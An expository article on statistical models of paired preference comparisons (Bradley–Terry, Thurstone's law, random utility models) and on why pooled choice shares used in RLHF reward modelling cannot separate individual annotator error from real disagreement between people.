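# Individual error and disagreement between people in pooled preference comparisons

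## Two sources of variation in pooled comparisons

A paired comparison asks a person which of two options they prefer. Psychologists and statisticians have used such answers to build scales of taste and quality for about a century, and AI developers now use them to train chatbots by having people pick the better of two responses to the same request. The usual analysis pools many people's answers, ignoring who gave which, and gives each option one score. Answers vary because a person may answer the same question differently on another occasion, and because two people may have lasting differences in what they want. A single set of scores does not separate these two sources of variation.

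Suppose annotators, the people who compare options for a dataset, chose A over B in 70% of comparisons. This 70% is the pooled share, the fraction of all comparisons of A with B in which an annotator chose A. It could come from a noisy population, in which each annotator chooses A 70% of the time, or from a divided population, in which 70% of annotators always choose A and the other 30% always choose B.

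How to act on the 70% figure depends on which population produced it. If the noisy population's choices of B are slips, collecting more answers will correct for them: the majority favours A 78% of the time with three independent answers and 98% of the time with twenty-five. A system that always offers A then gives everyone what they prefer. In the divided population, more answers only measure the split more precisely, and a system that always offers A gives three people in ten the option they reliably reject. That may be the right decision, but it depends on whose preferences should count, which more data cannot settle.

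Voting theory has long distinguished error from disagreement. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast estimating a correct outcome from noisy votes with finding a compromise between people whose preferences differ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, apply this distinction to AI training. They argue that when annotators inherently disagree, fitting a score goes beyond statistical estimation and becomes a form of preference aggregation. This raises questions that cannot be answered by estimation, including which humans should provide input, a question listed in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024).

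*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This helps most users a little but greatly harms the students who needed the grant. Collecting ten times as much feedback from the same customers would not change the result.

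### The Bradley–Terry model

Most systems that learn from comparisons use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and that Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Each option has a score s, and the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B)])).

The right-hand form is the logistic function, σ, of the score difference. Equivalently, the score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. A's predicted win rate is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

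Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. If n(i, j) counts the comparisons in which annotators chose i over j, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σ n(i, j) · log σ(s(i) − s(j)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Take 100 comparisons of A with B, of which A won 70, and write d for the score difference. The log-likelihood is 70 log σ(d) + 30 log σ(−d). Its slope, 70 − 100σ(d), reaches zero where σ(d) = 0.7, which puts d at log(70/30), or about 0.85. (With more than two options the fit has to reconcile many pairs at once, and under simple conditions it ranks them as a Borda vote would.)

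The calculation uses only the counts, so it gives 0.85 for both the noisy and the divided population. This value describes every member of the noisy population but nobody in the divided one, where fitting the model to one person's answers alone would make the estimated difference increase without limit if that person always picks A, or decrease without limit if they always pick B.

The Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with both individual error and disagreement between people. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive it from annotators who are each perfectly consistent. Each response has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the annotator always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution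 across annotators, a randomly drawn annotator chooses A with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The only randomness is in which annotator is drawn. Sun and colleagues add that the same model follows from fixed scores and a random element in the comparison itself.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

The standard training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its three steps as used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train a language model to imitate those answers. Second, contractors rank several responses to the same prompt, and the developers use the rankings to fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number.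 Third, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses receive high numbers from the reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

The reward model r replaces the list of separate scores. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the developers minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

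which is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Because the network computes its number from the text, it can also score responses that nobody has compared. It has to, since in typical preference data, as Sun and colleagues point out, any given response meets only one other response, once. So there is seldom an actual 70% to look at. The network infers a share from answers to similar pairs, which usually come from different people.

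Comparisons lose the annotator's identity when they become triples of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. Developers often have that information earlier. OpenAI's team kept all the pairs from one contractor's ranking together in training, because the pairs were so correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit. Their loss function still had no term for the contractor. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which also removes the record of how annotators split. MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators in its training portion, does keep their identifiers, however, and the method in *RE-PO* (2025) uses them to estimate each person's reliability.

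The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change it. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal language model under the usual training objective. A reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer about tax therefore does not mean that annotators valued the poem more. The InstructGPT team set the arbitrary level by shifting all rewards so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend, would fix the reward levels of different prompts relative to each other, but comparisons usually involve a single prompt.

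That training objective is the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), so a modest difference in reward can produce a very large difference in behaviour. If β is 0.1, for illustration, a reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4,800. A language model that began by producing A and B equally often would then almost never produce B. People in the noisy population would have little reason to object, but in the divided population, 30% of people would almost never get the response they always choose. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss, so it doesn't distinguish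 the two populations either.

### Defining the two sources

Let p(i) be the probability that person i chooses A over B on a randomly selected occasion. Within-person noise is variation in one person's answers to the same comparison on different occasions. It is greatest when p(i) is 0.5 and absent when p(i) is 0 or 1. Between-person disagreement is variation that comes from differences in people's stable tendencies to choose one option over the other, so it exists whenever p(i) differs from person to person. In the noisy population, p(i) is 0.7 for everyone. In the divided population, it is 1 for seven people in ten and 0 for the rest.

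The pooled share is the average of the p(i). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models the problem this way, with separate utilities for each annotator plus a random disturbance, so the average combines both sources of variation. Real populations presumably contain some of each. If half the people choose A nine times in ten and the other half toss a coin, the pooled share is again 70%, and only repeated answers from the same people can show how much of the variance comes from each source.

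Within-person noise occurs in practice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. Where they had originally called one response only slightly better, they favoured it again in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is tiny, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that annotators simply report fixed preferences.

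Developers more often publish the rate at which different people agree, but this is much less informative. Two random members of the noisy population agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, and so do two random members of the divided population. A rate such as the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT contractors therefore doesn't by itself separate error from disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Individual errors may have averaged out, but a majority vote in a divided population would produce a similar rise if the researchers happened to share the majority's taste. The researchers' agreement with each other is more informative. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons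 they had discussed. Discussion probably exposed oversights and differing readings of the task, though some of the gain may have come from people deferring to a colleague.

Current work still does not separate the two sources. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates annotators by adding Gaussian noise to a single true reward and describes the result as a realistic level of annotator disagreement, although the simulated annotators all have the same underlying preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats annotators who "make mistakes or disagree" as label noise, just after observing that one user may want a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Siththaranjan and colleagues combine the sources deliberately. Their term "hidden context" covers anything that affects an annotator's answer but is not given to the model, including both momentary error and the annotator's identity.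 This grouping makes sense for predicting a fitted score, because both sources affect the fit in the same way, but it is too coarse for deciding what to do about the variation.

### Awkward cases

Both definitions describe behaviour and leave its causes open, so some cases land on a side where they look out of place.

Some differences between annotators come from stable misreadings of the instructions. Asked to choose the more helpful response, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, another actionable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such people can give perfectly consistent answers when asked again. By the definition above, their differences are between-person disagreement, but the remedy is a clearer instruction, which doesn't require weighing one group's values against another's.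 Repeating the question will not reveal the problem, and developers may not know how common it is. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

Variation within one person can come from mood rather than error. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine annotators whose preferences depend on the day of the week. Someone who likes brisk answers on Monday and chatty ones on Saturday shows within-person noise but makes no mistake on either day, and a model given the date could predict the change. The amount of this variation a study finds also depends on the time between answers. Someone who answers twice within ten minutes is in the same mood both times, so a passing state will look like a stable tendency.

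People also form some preferences while answering. Psychologists have argued for decades that people often assemble a judgment from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. One annotator scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classify this as a constructed preference. Another annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers classify as a non-attitude, a response with no preference behind it. They sorted 44 such cases and attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to construction. However, they had selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the proportions do not show how common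 either is in the whole dataset.

Constructed preferences complicate the noisy population too. A person who chooses A in seven contexts out of ten may have a weak preference for A that depends on which considerations come to mind, and may have made no errors. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. Averaging the person's answers then summarises their preference instead of removing mistakes. Averaging also removes mistakes only if they lean in no particular direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, and leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the association between consistency and higher ratings could be an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly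 everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

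## Thurstone's law and the step from one judge to many

The standard model of noisy comparison began as an account of one person's inconsistency. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, introduced it in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. In the same paper, he extended it to groups in which each person makes each comparison only once. He kept the equation, but the variation it described now came from both individual error and disagreement between people.

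### One judge, many occasions

A judge who lifts the same two cylinders several hundred times will sometimes call one heavier and sometimes the other. Thurstone inferred that the judge's inner response to each cylinder fluctuates. He called this response the discriminal process, a name chosen to leave open whether it is mental or physiological. The position of the most frequent response is the stimulus's scale value, S. The standard deviation of the responses is its discriminal dispersion, σ, which is large for an ambiguous stimulus and small for a clear one.

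These inner responses can't be measured directly, so Thurstone defined the scale by spacing the stimuli to make one judge's responses to each of them normally distributed. Normality is therefore part of the definition for a single judge, but it still has testable consequences, because the spacing he worked out from one stimulus should match the spacing he worked out from another.

In each comparison the judge has one response to each stimulus and chooses the stimulus with the higher one. The difference between the two responses has mean S₁ − S₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two responses' deviations from their usual values. The judge chooses stimulus 1 whenever this difference is above zero. If p is the share of judgments in which that happens, and x is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it, then

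S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

This is the law of comparative judgment. A share of 50% gives x = 0, and a share of 70% gives x = 0.52.

The correlation r can be positive or negative. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both handwriting specimens, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because a specimen that looks unusually good makes the one beside it look worse. A positive r narrows the spread of the difference, so the same distance on the scale produces a more uneven split of judgments.

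The distance depends on the dispersions as well as the share. Thurstone's example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* has three specimens, A, B and C, each with a dispersion one and a half times that of the one before. B lies above A by A's dispersion, and C lies above B by B's dispersion. The law gives a share of 71% for both B over A and C over B, although the second gap is one and a half times the first.

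### The five cases

Thurstone distinguished five versions of the law, partly by who makes the judgments and partly by how much the analyst assumes.

| Case | Who judges | Main assumption | Right-hand side of the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | One judge, many times | r is the same for every pair | x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) |
| II | Many judges, once per pair | Responses are normal across the group | As in Case I |
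| III | Either | r = 0 | x · √(σ₁² + σ₂²) |
| IV | Either | r = 0, dispersions nearly equal | 0.707 · x · (σ₁ + σ₂) |
| V | Either | r = 0, dispersions equal | 1.414 · x · σ |

Without some of these assumptions, the problem can't be solved. With n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 observed shares, and if every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than shares. Assuming a single r for all pairs reduces the unknowns to 2n − 1, so the analyst needs at least five stimuli, which supply ten shares for nine unknowns. Cases III to V mostly save arithmetic, which mattered when people did it by hand. The approximation in Case IV is only about 2% off when one dispersion is 1.5 times the other. Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful. He thought Case V was suitable for coarse scaling and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test.

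Case II uses the same equation as Case I but takes its data from a different source. *Selectivity in Probabilistic Causality* (2011) describes this as the only difference between the two cases. In Case I, one observer judges the pairs repeatedly, while in Case II, each member of a group judges every pair once.

Thurstone acknowledged that normality, which is true by definition for one judge, is an assumption for a group. He thought the assumption was probably safe for the apparent weight of a cylinder. He was less certain about handwriting or English composition, but he accepted it for practical purposes, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". He offered no evidence that judgments differ between people in the same way that one person's judgments differ from day to day.

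Strictly, the equation requires only that the difference between responses, taken over the whole group, be normally distributed. In Case I, σ measures how much one judge's responses vary, but in Case II it also includes lasting differences between judges, and r includes any tendency of some judges to rate everything highly.

An invented example shows why Thurstone excluded split groups. Suppose 70% of a group prefer A to B by 1 unit on average, the other 30% prefer B by 4 units, and everyone's difference fluctuates from occasion to occasion with variance 1. The average difference is half a unit in B's favour, and the total variance is 6.25. A normal distribution with that mean and variance would give A a share of 42%. The actual share is 59%, because the majority choose A 84% of the time and the minority almost never do. Applying Case II to this share would put A above B on the scale, which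 is the wrong order if the scale is meant to show the group's average response.

### The seriousness of crimes

Thurstone applied the group version to moral opinion in another 1927 paper, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He listed nineteen offences, including vagrancy, bootlegging, forgery, rape and homicide, and gave all 171 possible pairs to 266 students at the University of Chicago. He told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, and to guess if the two seemed equal. They also received a sheet of definitions, because some students in the preliminary trials had not known the terms. No pair had more than five answers missing.

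He then counted the choices for each pair across all students. For example, 75.4% of them judged forgery more serious than bootlegging. He converted each share into its x, assumed for simplicity that the spread of the difference was the same for every pair, and added up the results to place the offences on a line, with vagrancy at zero. All four sex offences ranked above every property offence. Rape ranked above homicide, although 56% of the students had called homicide worse in the direct comparison. An offence's position on the scale also depends on how it compares with the other seventeen, but Thurstone allowed that the reversal might just reflect unreliable data.

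Thurstone meant the scale to measure seriousness as these students judged it. He set aside the objective consequences of each crime and accepted that the group might be quite wrong by some outside standard, but he still called the spread of responses to an offence its "standard error of observation". The name suits the case he used to derive the equations, in which one person judges the list repeatedly and feels more lenient on some occasions than on others. It suits his data less well, because a student who thinks adultery trivial and another who thinks it grave may both be reporting their views accurately, yet the gap between them still counts towards the standard error.

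Thurstone noticed the problem. He called the move from one observer to 266 "a weak point in the argument" and supported it with an assumption: each offence has some mean seriousness for the whole group, and extreme judgments are rarer than judgments near that mean. Two checks reassured him. If opinions had been spread evenly over a range, with no bunching in the middle, plotting the shares for one offence against the shares for another would have given straight lines, and it did not. And the finished scale reproduced the observed shares fairly well. For this second check he estimated a separate standard error for each offence. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a standard error of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. The predicted x is

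(2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.94,

so about 83% of students should call seduction worse. The observed figure was 82%. Some other predictions missed by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points, which is a lot for shares based on 266 people, though Thurstone judged the overall fit good.

Both checks concern the shape of the total spread and cannot show where it came from. Forgery's larger standard error could mean that each student was unsure about forgery or that the students firmly disagreed about it. The answer sheets contained a little more evidence than his table, because counting the choices pair by pair discards the patterns in each student's answers. A student who ranked arson above libel, libel above perjury and perjury above arson might well have answered at least one of those pairs differently on another day. Such cycles are imperfect evidence of uncertainty, though. As Cattelan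 (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, they can also be systematic when different aspects of the options prevail in different comparisons.

### Equal dispersions and correlations

Case V, the version Thurstone trusted least, came into frequent use. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, found that it reproduced observed shares rather well. By then, the standard setting had become a group of judges instead of one. Mosteller defines the normal distribution over "a population of individuals" and mentions one person repeating all the comparisons as a variation.

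Mosteller's main result is that Case V does not require responses to be uncorrelated. If all options have dispersion σ and all pairs have the same correlation ρ, the difference between two responses has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ) for every pair. The scale has no natural unit, so the analyst can set this variance to 1 and calculate as before. Mosteller considered this a great relaxation. He could easily imagine attitude items with nearly equal correlations, such as 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but not a set of items that were all uncorrelated.

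In a group, a positive correlation can arise because some people judge all crime more severely than others. Their extra severity raises their responses to both offences in a pair, so it cancels when they compare the two. The correlation still changes the average difference that a given share of wins implies. With dispersions of 1 and an average difference of 1, A wins 76% of comparisons if ρ is 0 and 84% if ρ is 0.5. An analyst who sets the variance of the difference to 1 in both cases will report a larger average difference in the second, although the true one is the same.

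Unequal dispersions distort the scale more. In a second part of the work, Mosteller showed that if one option has an aberrant standard deviation, the method spaces all the others correctly and misplaces only that one. Under the formula, an unusually wide spread pulls all of that option's shares towards 50%, so it lands too close to the average of the rest. If one of five uncorrelated options has twice the dispersion of the others, Mosteller's least-squares method places it only about two-thirds as far from the others' average as it should be. In a group, the option with the wide spread may be the divisive one, in which case the scale presents it as middling.

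Comparisons reveal only differences between responses, which also undermines the distinctions among the five cases. Cattelan describes three options in two ways that no set of comparisons could distinguish. The first has equal dispersions and no correlations, as in Case V, and the second has variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, with some positive correlations. The difference between any two options has variance 2 in both. Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, calls Thurstone's case distinctions misleading because each case stands for a class of equivalent patterns of variance and correlation.

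### The pooled share with both sources written out

None of the five cases has separate terms for wavering and disagreement. Böckenholt credits R. Darrell Bock with supplying them in 1958, in a model where each person has their own average evaluation of each option and a random part varies from one evaluation to the next. Splitting the person's average into a group mean and a personal deviation gives the utility of option j for person i on occasion t:

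u(i, j, t) = μ(j) + b(i, j) + e(i, j, t).

Here μ(j) is the option's mean over everyone, b(i, j) is the person's stable departure from that mean, and e(i, j, t) is the occasional error. Person i chooses A over B on occasion t if u(i, A, t) − u(i, B, t) is above zero. That difference is

m + b(i) + e(i, t),

where m = μ(A) − μ(B), b(i) is the person's deviation for A minus their deviation for B, and e(i, t) is the corresponding difference in errors. Suppose b(i) is normal across people with mean zero and variance τ², the between-person variance. Suppose e(i, t) is normal across occasions with mean zero and variance ω², the within-person variance, which is the same for everyone, and that it is independent of b(i). Both variances refer to the difference between A and B, so anything that shifts a person's view of both options equally has already dropped out.

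For one person, b(i) is fixed and only the error varies. Their chance of choosing A is

p(i) = Φ((m + b(i)) / ω),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a value of x into a share. The pooled share averages p(i) over people, so it is the chance that a randomly drawn person chooses A on a randomly drawn occasion, when b(i) and e(i, t) both vary. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances, so

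pooled share = Φ(m / √(τ² + ω²)).

With a mean difference of 1, a between-person variance of 4 and a within-person variance of 1, the pooled share is Φ(1/√5) = Φ(0.447), or 67.3%. The share would be the same if everyone had the same stable view and the within-person variance were 5, because the total variance would still be 5.

The two figures come from very different populations. Where everyone shares one view, each person chooses A 67.3% of the time and nobody leans towards B. In the mixed population, a person with average tastes chooses A 84% of the time. Someone one standard deviation further towards A chooses it 99.9% of the time, and someone one standard deviation the other way, 16%. About 31% of the mixed population have a stable leaning towards B. A count of A's wins does not separate this disagreement from individual error, and Böckenholt notes the same confounding when people rank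 a set of options only once.

Analysts usually take the total spread of judgements, which combines variation within and between observers, as the unit of measurement. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) explains Case V for studies of image quality and states that one normal distribution covers both kinds of variation. It sets the spread of that distribution so that two images are one unit apart when 75% of the choices favour one of them. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), on where map labels should sit relative to their points, merges the two sources in the same way and sets the variance of the difference to 1. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) also fixes the standard deviation at 1, on the ground that the scale is arbitrary. This choice is harmless for computing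 scores within one dataset, but it makes the unit depend on that dataset's total spread.

The distance is m/√(τ² + ω²), so more of either kind of variation shrinks it. With a mean difference of 1, a within-person variance of 1 and no disagreement, the distance is 1 and the pooled share is 84%. Adding 4 to either variance reduces the distance to 0.447. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve but behaves in much the same way, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk regard its differences from Thurstone's model as minor. Fitted to the pooled shares in this example, it would give a score gap of 1.67 without disagreement and 0.72 with it. The mean difference in utility is 1 in both cases, and the smaller gap does not mean that people care less about the choice between A and B.

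The unit can also change while everyone's preferences stay the same. Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, suggested that practice reduces a judge's dispersions. A practised observer distinguishes two lights more reliably, though neither light looks brighter. Practice might similarly reduce annotators' within-person variance, but the effect on the pooled share would depend on how much of the total variance was within-person. If practice halved the within-person variance, the share would rise from 67.3% to 73.6% in the population that shares one view, but only to 68.1% in the mixed one. Even perfectly consistent annotators in the mixed population would choose A only 69.1% of the time, because the 31% who lean towards B would choose B every time.

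## Why pooled choice shares cannot separate noise from disagreement

In Thurstone's Case II, the pooled share depends on between-person and within-person variance only through their sum, so it cannot be used to separate the two. The same problem arises whether or not the two sources of variation are normally distributed, and it extends to choices from menus of three or more options.

For a single pair, the pooled share determines the total variance of the answers but not how much of it is within-person or between-person. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, and let p(i) be person i's probability of choosing A. If the pooled share is 70%, the variance of a randomly drawn answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This is the sum of the within-person part, which is the average of p(i)(1 − p(i)), and the between-person part, which is the variance of p(i) across people. In the noisy population,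 where everyone chooses A 70% of the time, all 0.21 is within-person. In the divided population, where 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, all of it is between-person. If half the people choose A nine times in ten and the rest toss a coin, the within-person part is 0.17 and the between-person part is 0.04.

Adding more options narrows down which preferences are present, because the shares for different pairs constrain one another. But the shares still don't show whether those preferences belong to different people or to the same people at different moments.

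### A population or one changeable person

Three options, A, B and C, have six possible rankings. If each ranking has a weight and the weights add to 1, the share choosing A over B is the total weight of the rankings that place A above B, which are ABC, ACB and CAB.

The weights on the rankings can describe a population in which each person always follows one fixed ranking. A randomly drawn person then chooses A over B with a probability equal to the total weight of the rankings that place A above B. The weights can also describe one person who draws a ranking at random before each comparison and uses it only for that comparison. This person chooses A over B with the same probability. All the variation is between people in the first case and within one person in the second, but the shares match for every pair and every larger menu. If each person instead draws from their own distribution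 over rankings, the shares depend only on the average of those distributions, so they still match when that average equals the original weights.

Economists call this a random utility model. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020) recounts Block and Marschak's 1960 result that, under specified conditions, randomly varying utilities can produce a set of choices exactly when some probability distribution over rankings can. The equivalence between a population and a single chooser therefore holds for Thurstone's normal curves, the Bradley–Terry model and many models with no convenient formula.

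A better method of fitting the reward model cannot separate noise from disagreement. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that the preference information in a reward model's training data is the probability of preferring one response to the other for each prompt and pair, however the answers arose. If two populations have the same probabilities, both are equally likely to produce any given dataset of separate, unlinked answers, so neither more comparisons nor a larger network will tell them apart.

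### What the shares do rule out

Some sets of shares can't come from any distribution over rankings. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. It follows that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is at most 1 for each individual ranking, so its average over rankings is also at most 1. This bound is the triangle inequality, and it applies to any three options in any order. With up to five options, any pairwise shares that satisfy all the triangle inequalities can come from some distribution over rankings, but with six or more, the shares must also meet further conditions.

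In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) illustrate the inequality with a dissertation adviser who chooses between campus meeting places. He picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If he follows a ranking on each occasion, he must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, so an observed 70% is impossible.

Larger menus add conditions of their own. Suppose people can choose from A and B, or from A, B and C. Anyone who picks A from the pair but not from the full menu must have the ranking CAB. The weight of CAB is therefore the share choosing A from the pair minus the share choosing A from all three, and this difference can't be negative. In general, the weight of the rankings that put option x above everything else in menu M and below everything outside it is

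q(x, M) = Σ (−1)^(|N| − |M|) · P(x from N),

where the sum runs over all menus N that contain M, including M itself, and |N| is the number of options in N. These quantities are the Block–Marschak polynomials. Block and Marschak proved that none of them can be negative if the choices come from rankings. According to *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), Falmagne proved the converse in 1978: if none is negative, some distribution over rankings produces the choices.

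A violation of these conditions rules out a population of people who have fixed rankings and never make errors, but it doesn't rule out noise. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and B to C, and makes errors 10% of the time on each of those pairs but 30% of the time on A against C. Their shares are the adviser's 90%, 90% and 70%. Pooled shares can therefore sometimes show that within-person noise is present, if nobody's own preferences are circular. They can never show that people disagree, because any shares could come from a population in which everyone chooses each option with the pooled probability.

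### Three camps and a cycle

The equivalence is easiest to see when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the population is split equally among three fixed rankings.

| Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Pooled share | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

Two-thirds of the population prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. It predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if everyone were indifferent, although everyone in this population has a firm preference in every comparison.

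One person can produce the same data. Regenwetter and colleagues describe another adviser, who always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching. She teaches next to A on Mondays, B on Wednesdays and C on Fridays. Ranked by distance, her preferences on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Her student sees only that she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and B over C and C over A equally often, and he begins to doubt that she is rational.

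In this example, the pairwise shares determine the distribution over rankings. Each of the six possible rankings agrees with either one or two of the three majority choices. The three majority shares add up to 2, so every ranking present must agree with two, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. Each must then have a weight of one third. Chambers and Turansick (2024) also show that unlimited choice data would uniquely determine this distribution, known as the Latin square. Even so, nobody could tell from the shares whether the three rankings belong to three camps or to one adviser.

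Linking answers to the person who gave them could help separate noise from disagreement. A member of one of the camps, asked about all three pairs, will never answer in a circle, while a person who draws a new ranking for each comparison will do so with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. That is the highest rate such a person can reach with three options, and it falls when the shares are more lopsided. If the shares are 80% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 90% for A over C, a person who redraws every time will answer in a circle only 10% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) therefore warn that a small number of cycles does not prove that people have fixed preferences and make occasional mistakes.

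Psychologists have disputed what such cycles mean for individuals. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky offered people every pair from a set of five gambles 20 times and treated the gamble they chose more often in each pair as the one they preferred. Under this definition, a person whose majority choices form a cycle has intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues instead tested Tversky's data, and data from more than 20 other studies, against the triangle inequalities. They found violations no more often than chance would produce, so most of these people could have had a consistent ranking at every moment.

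That doesn't show that they redrew their rankings from one choice to the next. In a published reply, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) contrasts this account with one in which a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of trials and makes random errors. The two accounts describe the same person but differ in how much of the variation they attribute to error.

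### Populations with no ranking in common

Pairwise shares usually don't even determine which rankings are present. If half the population has the ranking ABC and half has CBA, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six rankings are equally common. Asking people to choose from all three options would distinguish these populations, because nobody in the first would choose B, while a third of the second would.

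With three options, the shares from all menus always determine the distribution over rankings, as Block and Marschak showed. With four, they may not. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, builds on a counterexample that Peter Fishburn published in 1998. In one population, half the people have the ranking abcd and half have badc. In the other, half have abdc and half have bacd. Both populations make the same choices from every menu:

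- If the menu contains both a and b, half choose a and half choose b.
- If it contains only one of them, everyone chooses that one.
- If it contains only c and d, half choose c and half choose d.

The populations have no ranking in common, and they differ in which preferences go together. In the abcd/badc population, people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in the abdc/bacd population they prefer d to c. A service that predicts one choice from another might guess that a user who chose a over b will prefer c to d. That guess is always right in the abcd/badc population and always wrong in the other.

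Turansick explains the failure by treating each ranking as a sequence in which the top remaining item is removed at each step. In Fishburn's example, half the population removes a and then b, while the other half removes b and then a. Everyone is left with c and d, and half removes c next while half removes d. The choice shares show both of these even splits, but not how many of the people who remove a first later remove c before d. Turansick proves that the distribution of rankings is unique exactly when no such ambiguity exists anywhere among the rankings that the data allow.

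The ambiguity is common. Turansick cites a 2015 result by McClellon: with four or more options, if every possible ranking has some followers, a different distribution over rankings always produces the same choices. An analyst can avoid this by ruling out rankings in advance, but Chambers and Turansick show that as the number of options grows, the fraction of all rankings that an identified model can include rapidly approaches zero.

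Some restrictions have a reasonable motivation. The 2017 model by Apesteguia and colleagues, which Turansick discusses, arranges the options in a known order and people's preferences along a line. Moving along the line, people may switch from the earlier to the later option in any pair, but never back. In Fishburn's example, with the options in the order a, b, c, d, only the abcd/badc population qualifies, because both of its switches go towards the later option. The data still don't favour that population over the alternative, which the analyst has excluded by assumption.

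### Good and bad Bradley–Terry fits

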